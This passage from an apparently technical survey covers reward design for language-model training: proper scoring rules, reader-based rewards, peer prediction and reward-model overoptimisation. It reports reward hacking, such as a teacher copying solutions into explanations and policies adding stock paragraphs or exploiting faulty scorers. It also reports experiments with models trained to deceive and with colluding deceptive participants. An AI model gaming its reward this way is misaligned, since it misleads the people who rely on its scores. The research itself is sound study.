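| 50/50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60/40 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 95/5 | −1.23 | 0.59 |

With a logarithmic reward, the honest text scores best on average. The overconfident text scores slightly better when A is true but much worse in the 40% of cases where B is true. If the reward were the probability itself, the overconfident text would score higher on average than the honest one, and a completely certain text would score higher still.

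A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best average score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The log score and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the forecast, are both strictly proper. Both also reward knowledge. If the policy finds out which answer is right and the reader ends up 99% sure of it, the log score rises to −0.01.

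### Training paragraphs on a reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, made the log score a reward for whole paragraphs. Their method, developed at Stanford University, has four steps:

1. A language model turns a trivia question into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about" its topic.
2. The policy writes the paragraph without seeing the original question.
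3. A reader gets the question and the paragraph and gives a probability to each possible answer.
4. The reward is the log of the probability given to the true answer.

The researchers would have preferred to reward the decisions people make after reading, but decisions are hard to trace back to a particular text. They chose forecasts instead because a person with calibrated forecasts can work out how well each course of action is likely to go. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, statements given a 40% chance of being true are true 40% of the time.

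The researchers first trained the policy to express doubt. For each request, they sampled many paragraphs from Llama 2 7B and had another model summarise them, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. A claim found in 90% of the samples might be introduced with "I am 90% sure that". They trained Llama 2 to imitate these summaries, then started reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

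During training, two small models acted as the reader. One extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. The second model scored each answer separately, so its probabilities could add up to more than one. The policy might then have earned reward by making several answers look certain, so the researchers penalized totals that differed from one. They also kept a KL penalty to limit how much the policy could exploit the two models.

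They measured calibration error, the average gap between the reader's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer is right. The main baseline was trained with a reward for paragraphs that gave the correct answer.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, model reader | Calibration error, model reader | Accuracy, human readers | Calibration error, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correctness | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
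| Imitating summaries with stated confidence | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on forecasts | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

In the first row, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers (36.7% and 40.4%), as happens when readers treat every statement as certain. GPT-4 had the same problem when prompted normally, with 78% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.220, so a much less knowledgeable model gave its readers a better idea of what to trust.

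Imitating the summaries produced most of the improvement in calibration, but reinforcement learning reduced the error further and restored the lost accuracy. The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar material. For biomedical questions, the error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the correctness baseline.

A well-calibrated answer can still lack detail. When the model wrote biographies, a task it wasn't trained on, its claims were correct more often than those of the baseline trained for correctness, but Band and colleagues think this was partly because its claims were less precise. The reward depends on only one trivia question per paragraph, so it gives little credit for anything else a reader might want to know.

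### What followed

Llama 2 is now several generations old, and later work with proper scoring rules has mostly trained models to state their own confidence in short answers. One method, called RLCR, adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correctness, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles. The model gives its best guess and a probability $p$ of being right, and scores

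$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-p)^2 & \text{if the guess is right} \\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

An honest forecast earns $p^2$ on average. This gives the model little reason to work on hard questions, because improving its chance of being right from 5% to 10% raises the average score by only 0.0075, while a reward for accuracy would rise by 0.05. Consistent with this, Chandak and colleagues found that training on the Brier score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. They also found that training on accuracy alone damaged calibration, so they added the two rewards together.

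They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (2026), another study of forecasting, explains that this division can distort the probabilities a model learns to report. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and two rollouts give it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Under the log score, 0.6 does better on average, because 0.7 scores 0.15 higher when the event happens and 0.29 lower when it doesn't. But dividing by the standard deviation of a group of two turns every difference into +1 and −1. The 0.7 rollout then gets +1 when the event happens, which is 60% of the time, and −1 when it doesn't, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence even though the score is proper. Even without this problem, proper scores with the same best answer can train a model differently when GRPO compares rollouts, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points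 out.

These methods don't need a reader, because the model states the probability itself. There seems to be no published successor that rewards ordinary long answers based on a reader's forecasts. Later work instead applies the idea to texts written for other models.

### Explanations for a student model

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher at the company Sakana AI. The teacher receives a mathematics or programming problem together with its solution, and writes an explanation for a student model. Leaving out some details, the reward is

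$$r = \text{mean}\,\log \pi_s(s \mid q, e) \;-\; \lambda\,\text{mean}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(e \mid q, s)\,\|\,\pi_s(e \mid q)\big)$$

where $q$ is the problem, $s$ the solution, $e$ the explanation, $\pi_t$ the teacher and $\pi_s$ the student. Both means are over tokens.

The first term is high if the explanation makes the solution likely for the student. If this were the only term, the teacher could maximise it by copying the solution into the explanation. The second term penalises steps that the student would not have expected from the problem and the explanation so far. Suppose the teacher, which has seen the solution, gives the next token a 99% chance. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the penalty is about 0.5 if the student gives that token 60%, and about 4.5 if the student gives it 1%. A chain of small steps therefore receives a much smaller penalty than a sudden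 jump to the answer.

The researchers tested each teacher by training new students on its explanations and giving them problems from three tests of mathematics and science.

| Source of the explanations | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, edited afterwards | 46.6 |
| Teacher rewarded with the first term only | 34.1 |
| Teacher rewarded with both terms | 49.5 |

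Without the second term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its students ended up worse than untrained ones. This is reward hacking, since the student assigned the solution a higher probability without learning how to reach it. With both terms, a small teacher produced better lessons than a model many times its size. The test was demanding because the students had to solve new problems without the teacher's help.

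The second term would be harder to use for factual answers. A patient can't deduce from the question that the limit is six hours, so the answer has to contain something unexpected. Penalizing surprise would discourage the policy from including the facts the patient lacks. Stating the right number is also a good answer to a factual question, though it would defeat the purpose of a mathematics lesson.

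### Notes, memories and captions

A model that reads a long document in pieces has to keep notes. If the reward depends only on its final answer, all rollouts that answer correctly get the same score, whether their notes were focused or cluttered. *InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these rollouts by how much the notes raise the average log-probability per token that the model gives the true answer, compared with having no notes. This resembles rewards based on the policy's own probability of a reference, except that it rewards the notes.

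The researchers first checked whether the measure separated good evidence from bad. For each question, they mixed a genuine passage with two copies that had the crucial facts changed. Ranking by the gain nearly always put the genuine passage first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.98 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for the best measure of textual similarity.

In training, they applied the gain only to rollouts with a correct answer, because a wrong answer may have causes other than poor notes. On questions about large document collections, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.6% before training, 16.4% after training on correctness alone, and 19.5% with the gain added. On long conversations, the figures were 5.6%, 10.0% and 12.8%. These improvements are modest and come from a small experiment with 512 training examples.

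A harder problem is writing notes before knowing the question. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemLife*, a study from Meta, trained a model to describe video from a wearable camera so that another model could later answer questions about the wearer's life. They split the information lost between the video and the reader into two parts:

$$H(A \mid Q, C) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q, M) + I(A; M \mid Q, C)$$

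The left side is how much more uncertain the answer $A$ to question $Q$ is given the retrieved notes $C$ than given the whole video $V$. The first term on the right is the uncertainty from what the written memory $M$ left out, and the second is the uncertainty from what the search failed to find in $M$. The researchers give separate rewards for a memory being informative, meaning it contains the facts behind the known answers, and retrievable, meaning the reader's searches find it. They add a third reward for faithfulness, which they assess by checking the text against the video.

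| Reward for the memory writer | Accuracy, SuperMemory-VQA | Accuracy, EgoLifeQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.5% | 52.8% |
| Whether the reader answers correctly | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Retrievable and informative | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| Retrievable, informative and faithful | 60.4% | 56.6% |

The most direct reward, whether the reader answered correctly, hardly helped. The reader searches in several rounds and its choices vary, so its success is a noisy measure of the memory's quality. The faithfulness reward mattered most on EgoLifeQA, which was not used for training. Without it, the other two rewards left accuracy there below the starting model's. A reader's success on known questions may therefore need to be combined with a direct check on whether the text is true.

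The same idea works for captions. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards a caption according to how accurately a language model that can't see the image answers multiple-choice questions about it from the caption. The resulting 3-billion-parameter captioner did about as well as a 72-billion-parameter model on a test of caption quality.

Another model uses all these texts, and they don't have to be pleasant or quick for people to read. The results show that a reader's success can work as a reward, but not that this reward would produce good answers for people.

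### Who chooses the questions

A policy trained on quizzes learns to cover the material they test. In *MemLife*, training raised accuracy on questions about conversations from 63% to 80%, but accuracy on questions about things the wearer had seen, which were far rarer in the training data, fell from 44% to 39%. Xiong and colleagues don't show that this imbalance caused the decline, but a decline would be expected if the writer dropped some details to fit others.

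Questions may also be answerable without the text, so Xing and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on news questions without removing those whose wording gave away the answer, it got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for clues.

Like the rubric, a quiz on the eight key points of the advice about the operation misses false claims about anything else. A developer could add questions about each rollout's other claims, but someone would first have to find the correct answers in documents, which brings back the work and errors of claim checking.

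### Whether a model can stand in for a person

During training, the reader has to be a model. Band and colleagues found that people's forecasts were nearly as well calibrated as the model reader's, which is encouraging. However, they told people to ignore what they already knew, and many of the paragraphs gave confidence levels as percentages, which are easy to copy into a forecast.

Ordinary readers are harder for a language model to simulate. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) gave 30 science and engineering students six questions on each of 30 research topics, before and after they read a news article, a paper's abstract or a social media post. The students typically scored below 20% beforehand and around 80% after reading a news article. When a language model played the student, it got too many questions right and never chose "I do not know". Telling it to act like a particular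 kind of student barely helped.

The researchers made the model behave more like a human reader by having it write down what it remembered and answer only from those notes. It also had to give probabilities for all the options, including "I do not know". Its scores after reading a news article or an abstract then resembled the students' scores, but it still knew more than they did before reading. In training, if the simulated reader already knows the basics, explaining them earns no reward, and the policy may learn to skip what a real beginner needs.

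Soós and colleagues used the simulated reader to select articles for training a news generator, rather than to provide a reward in reinforcement learning. They report that people scored higher after reading articles chosen this way than after articles from a strong baseline. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to training a text generator on what human readers learn.

Even a suitable model can give misleading numbers if the developer reads its probabilities in the wrong place. In experiments by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (*Scoring the Wrong Question*, 2026), a model wrote a short note about a passage, and a reader used only the note to answer a question. A forecasting model then predicted how many of 100 such readers would be right. The researchers took the forecast from the probabilities of five permitted numbers at the start of its reply. But several models began by answering the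 quoted question themselves, so nearly all the probability was on the letters A to D. Rescaling the tiny probability left on the five numbers still produced normal-looking forecasts, but they were no better than chance at telling successful notes from unsuccessful ones (0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the figure to 0.62. A reward computed in the first way would have been almost pure noise, and a developer could not have detected this from the scores alone.

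### Text that suits only one reader

A policy trained against one model may learn wording that works only for that model. The risk is greatest when the same model writes and reads, as in *InfoMem*, because it could develop abbreviations that no other model can interpret. Testing with a different reader can check for this. Xiong and colleagues trained their writer with a 9-billion-parameter reader, and accuracy with that reader rose by 3.8 points on both tests. With a 27-billion-parameter reader, it rose by only 1.0 and 0.6 points. Part of the gain may have depended on the original reader, although the stronger one also had less room to improve. Explanations from the Sakana teacher transferred better. Students with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.2 after training on them, compared with 71.5 for students trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

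Only tests with people can show whether answers meant for people help them. During training, a KL penalty should help keep the language ordinary, and a developer could also use several different reader models, so that a code only one of them understands earns less reward.

### What a quiz doesn't measure

Two readers can know the same thing and act differently. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined answers about whether anyone had already studied a research question. After an answer that plainly called the question open, 23% of readers recommended that the project explain what it adds to earlier work, compared with 84% after other answers, most of which hedged. The paper suggests that hedging can make a project seem less new even to readers who recognise that its question is open. Both kinds of answer could then get the same score on a quiz about whether the question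 is open, even though they lead readers to make different recommendations. This is a problem for the assumption that good forecasts lead to good decisions.

A quiz score also doesn't measure how much of the reader's time an answer takes. Adding a paragraph can raise the expected score and never lowers it if the reader ignores what isn't needed, which is easier for a reader model than for an anxious person. *CapRL++* (2026), which extends the caption method to video, added a length term to balance length against informativeness.

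Some of what people value may be hard to turn into questions. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems that wrote research reports for an evaluation of search-based writing. On 13 of 17 topics, human assessors preferred the system that covered fewer of the required points. Its reports were shorter on average and easier to read on every topic, but a larger difference in readability didn't predict a stronger preference. The reason for the preference is still unclear, and a quiz on the required points would probably have favoured the other system.

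## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

A quiz on what a reader has learned needs known answers, and for many questions nobody has them. Peer prediction instead rewards respondents more when their answers make it easier to predict what someone else, working separately, will say. Economists designed the method to pay people for honest reviews, and AI researchers have since used it to score language models and, in a few experiments, to train them.

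### Paying for information instead of agreement

Suppose several people try the same product, and each reports whether it was good or bad. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser explain why paying them to agree with one another doesn't work. In their example, half of all products are high quality and half are low. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85% of the time and a low-quality one 45% of the time. If a rater has a bad experience, the product is probably low quality, but the next person still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A rater paid to agree with that person therefore does better by lying and saying "good".

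In peer prediction, the payer uses each report to calculate the probability that the next rater will say "good". The first rater earns the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the next rater's actual answer. This log score is proper, which means that an accurate forecast earns the most on average. The table shows the options for the rater who had the bad experience. The last row, which is not in the original example, is for a report too vague to change the forecast.

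| Report | Chance of agreeing with the next rater | Forecast that the next rater says "good" | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (honest) | 46% | 54% | −0.69 |
| "Good" (the popular view) | 54% | 71% | −0.75 |
| Nothing definite | – | 65% | −0.72 |

The honest report scores best, even though it is less likely to match the next report. The differences in score are small because one person's experience is only weak evidence about another's.

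This result depends on several assumptions. The payer and the raters must share a prior, meaning they agree on all the probabilities in the example before anyone tries the product. The raters' experiences must also be independent once the product's quality is fixed, so that only quality connects their reports. And each rater must expect the others to be honest. If all raters agree to say "good" every time, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest raters average about −0.63. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude this way.

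*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes the advantage of popular answers differently, by giving high scores to answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. If they expect 10% of people to say "bad" and 25% do, "bad" scores well even though most people disagree with it.

### From ratings to written answers

A payer can calculate forecasts for two possible ratings, but not for every possible paragraph. A language model can forecast paragraphs because it assigns a probability to any text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored reviews of scientific papers by how much each one helped a model predict another review of the same paper. On average, human reviews scored highest, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's.

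One review can also help predict another for uninteresting reasons, such as a shared writing style or phrases taken from the paper's abstract. To reduce this, Lu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reviews in a standard style. In one version, they also counted only what a review added beyond the abstract, which lowered the scores of machine-written reviews further.

### Scoring models against one another

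Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to training language models. Their method works as follows:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is. It sees the question and three earlier questions with that participant's answers, which show the participant's habits.
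3. The expert estimates the probability again after also reading a second participant's answers, including the one to the current question.
4. The second participant's score is the increase in log-probability, added up over all the answers to be predicted.

$$S_s = \sum_t \big[\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)\big]$$

Here $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is an answer the expert tries to predict. The calculation is the same as for a reader's information gain, except that another model's answer replaces the known answer.

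In the paper's example, three participants answer a question about when a rule of legal evidence does not apply. Eve's answer involves an expert in mind-reading. Conditioning on it lowers the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve loses 16.4 points on that pair. The final scores are −16.7 for Eve, 34.9 for Ruth and 33.8 for Grace. Ruth and Grace choose different options, so at least one is wrong, but their scores differ by only 1.1 points.

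The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. The idea is that an informed answer helps the expert predict less informed ones, as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone has the same prior. When the other participants answer honestly and the expert reports its true probabilities, no participant can raise its expected score by changing its answer. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. For example, if every participant always gave the same answer, an expert that knew this could predict the answer without help, and nobody would earn anything. A second theorem shows that when participants and experts have different priors, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if both groups are large and their priors come from the same population.

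"Honest" here means that a model reports what it believes. The theorems don't guarantee that its beliefs are correct.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

The training experiment used 37,079 questions from tests of mathematics, science, law and other subjects. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. For each question, the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which produced 120,000 pairs in all.

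They then took Llama-3.1-8B, which had an accuracy of 50.80%, damaged it by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, and tried to repair it with DPO on the pairs.

| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Best accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.10% | 47.91% | 62% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

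The paper describes this as recovering most of the loss, though in two of the three cases the recovery was only about half. The comparison with ordinary judges is more impressive, because pairs chosen by a 7-billion-parameter judge, about 50 times the size of the expert, led to a smaller recovery.

The experiment shows that peer prediction can help undo deception, but not that it can teach a model anything new. The same training had little effect on an undamaged model. The training also put little optimization pressure on the score, because the policy doesn't generate new answers during DPO. Three of the four participants were honest, which made the deceptive one easier to identify.

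Qiu and colleagues say that typical answers were 300 to 1,000 words long, including the reasoning. But their settings capped answers at 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, so the upper figure is hard to reconcile with the experiment. Unlike most requests for long answers, the questions had final answers that a rule could check. Accuracy measured only whether those final answers were correct.

Across groups of questions, the correlation between a model's peer prediction score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Many long factual answers are more like general knowledge than mathematics.

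### Labels that predict one another

A related method uses mutual predictability to train a reward model without human ratings. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with unlabelled examples, such as pairs of answers where either could be better. They search for the set of labels that makes each label easiest for the model to predict from all the others. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so they add simple logical rules. For example, A and B can't each be better than the other.

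Researchers at Anthropic labelled 5,000 pairs of answers this way and used them to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. This is the closest of these experiments to ordinary reinforcement learning on open-ended answers. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't show whether people found the answers more accurate or useful.

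The method can bring out only a standard that the model already has. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. The model's standard may also be wrong.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They treated the last answer as the group's conclusion and measured how well each earlier answer predicted it. Training raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the test. This isn't evidence for peer prediction as a reward, because each model trained most strongly on its own answers when they predicted the conclusion poorly, and a reward would instead favor answers that predicted it well.

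### Asking what two texts share

Computing these scores requires access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model a simple question instead, namely whether two texts seem to come from the same source. Some pairs really do, such as two summaries of the same article, and the rest combine texts about different sources. The score is

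$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

where TPR is the share of same-source pairs that the model recognises, and TNR is the share of mixed pairs that it rejects. If it recognises 90% of the first kind and rejects 80% of the second, the score is 0.7. Guessing gives 0 on average.

The argument for this measure relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If a writer only alters or removes what they learned from the source, the result can't share more information with another text about that source than the unaltered version did. Distorting a summary can therefore lower its true score but not raise it.

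The researchers tested the measure on translations, summaries and reviews of papers. Models had written some of these faithfully and others under instructions to distort or skimp. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini both to compute the measure and as an ordinary judge of quality. They then disguised summaries of Reddit posts in four ways. The table gives the chance that each method ranks faithful work above problematic work, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

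| Change to the summaries | Shared information | Judge with the source | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some letters switched between upper and lower case | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Formatting tags added | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Meaningless padding added | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Repeated patterns inserted | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Before these changes, the figures were 0.772 for shared information and 0.655 for the judge with the source. The same model was therefore more reliable when asked about shared content than when asked about quality. But this advantage may depend on the model. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the source separated good work from bad more clearly than the new measure did on both datasets.

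The measure also misses serious falsehoods. Faithful reviews of scientific papers scored 0.901, reviews that misreported the papers' results scored 0.893, and human reviews scored 0.818. A review can get the main finding wrong and still contain plenty of detail that identifies the paper.

Robertson and Koyejo say that their measure captures information shared with peers, not correctness. They didn't use it to train a policy or test it against a writer who tries to maximise the overlap. Such a writer could include as many details from the source as possible, useful or not. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and reinforcement learning would push a policy towards any such strategy that raised its score.

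### Agreement is not truth

Peer prediction compares answers only with other answers. Suppose all the models produce answers containing the same false claim, that a patient may eat until two hours before an operation. Those answers would predict one another about as well as correct answers do. Similarly, INVENTIVE's ten false claims would not lower its score if other answers repeated them.

Models often repeat one another's errors. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer, and that more accurate models had more similar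 errors. Better models may therefore be less independent, which is a problem for any method that treats their answers as separate evidence.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, even though different companies built the models. These correlations overstate how much the models share flaws, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

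Qiu and colleagues reply that their method does more than reward similarity to the majority. They tested participants from three model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models so that a vote would have tied, and small experts could still tell honesty from deception. They found the same pattern with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had made misleading. These experiments answer the simplest version of the objection, but they concern models that lie about what they believe, so they don't show what happens when honest models share a mistake.

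The scores were also a weak guide to correctness. The researchers measured how closely they tracked whether individual answers were right, with experts and judges of different sizes:

| Size of the expert or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

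Small experts did better than small judges, which supports the paper's claim that peer prediction works best when the expert is much weaker than the participants. But with the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The researchers point out that correlations are low whenever one variable is simply right or wrong, which explains why the correlations between score and correctness are small but not why some are negative. They recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some known answers.

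Their theorems don't cover collusion, and their experiments on it had mixed results. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were inconsistent when three were. The deceptive participants had the same instructions to deceive but couldn't coordinate their answers, so deliberate collusion could be harder to detect.

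Reinforcement learning could produce coordination without any agreement. The theorem protects only against one participant changing its answer alone, but if the other answers are rollouts from the same policy, each update changes all of them at once. Suppose the policy starts adding a stock paragraph that depends on the question's topic. Each rollout then helps the expert predict that paragraph in the others, so all of them earn reward for it. The three earlier answers would reveal a paragraph that the policy always uses, but might not reveal one that changes with the topic.

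## Why optimising an imperfect reward goes wrong, and what limits it

A reward compresses many qualities into one number, as Wang and colleagues put it in their survey of reward hacking, so very different answers can get the same score. This is why stock paragraphs that make rollouts easier to predict from one another, headings that get scored as correct answers and disclaimers that fill out a rubric all raise the reward. Among answers with the same score, training favours those the policy can produce most easily. The usual summary is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law doesn't cover how fast this happens or how bad it gets, which both depend mostly on the scorer's errors.

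### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise a reward involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score $U$ is the answer's true quality $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The second formula holds when quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If they also have the same spread, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 2.5 points above average is then expected to be 1.25 points better than average, with scoring error making up the other 1.25 points. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set still improves quality, but on average by only half as much as it raises the score.

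If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose a scorer is perfect for 999 answers in 1,000. In the remaining one, a fault adds a bonus far larger than any difference in quality, and these bonuses vary so widely that the faulty answer with the largest bonus wins, whatever its quality. The table gives the average true quality of the winning answer, in standard deviations above the mean.

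| Answers sampled | KL distance | Normal errors, same spread as quality | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The faulty scorer gives better results with 16 or 100 answers than with 10,000, because most groups that small don't contain a faulty answer. A group of 10,000 usually contains about ten, and the scorer almost always chooses one of them, which is no better than an answer picked at random.

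The KL distance measures how far this selection moves the distribution of answers from the original model's. An answer that outscores a share $u$ of the model's answers becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning answers gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84. The distance grows slowly because selection makes an answer at most $n$ times as likely.

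### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully for language models. Because enough human ratings would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

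True quality, as the gold model measured it, rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve later bends down. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, quality under best-of-n would peak at $d = 2$, a KL distance of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The researchers chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that its predictions held up well.

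Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and at a higher level. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy five times as large gained less from the training, and its quality peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point.

If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, harder selection would always bring some improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in quality to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its score no longer tracks quality. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true across the range of lengths in its training data.

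*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. The rubric runs whose HealthBench scores peaked and then fell show the same pattern.

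The exact formulas are less certain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, derived the largest reward gain possible at any KL distance. It showed that the growth in proportion to $d$ observed in earlier work is exact only in special cases, such as when rewards are normally distributed. In its tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while GRPO, PPO and DPO fell well short. Gao and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

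The experiment measures only how a proxy fails to imitate the gold model. The gold model is itself a reward model and can also fail to reflect what people need, which no refinement of the curves would reveal. For long answers, this second failure may be the larger one.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They prove that, over any set of policies whose probabilities can vary freely and continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

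This is far stricter than ranking answers correctly. Suppose a patient could get an excellent answer worth 3, an adequate one worth 2 or a dangerous one worth 0, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. The order is right. But a policy is a mixture of answers:

| Policy | True value | Proxy's value |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the adequate answer | 2 | 1 |
| Gives the excellent and the dangerous answer equally often | 1.5 | 1.5 |

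The proxy gives a higher expected reward to the policy that endangers half its patients. Expected reward depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, so a proxy with the wrong gaps can misrank policies that mix answers in different proportions.

Even among policies that score nearly as well as possible, no useful proxy is unhackable, because small continuous changes are still available. A useful unhackable proxy does exist for a finite list of policies, subject to a small condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found missing from the original statement. That result is of little use for language models, because training adjusts their probabilities continuously.

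The theorem shows that a harmful change to the policy could raise the proxy reward, but not that training will find one. It also counts reversals that nobody would worry about, such as an excellent policy that scores poorly and that training never discovers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points. They conclude that, in practice, safety has to come from restricting the policies or the amount of optimisation, because no realistic reward will provide it alone.

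### Why a KL penalty can fail

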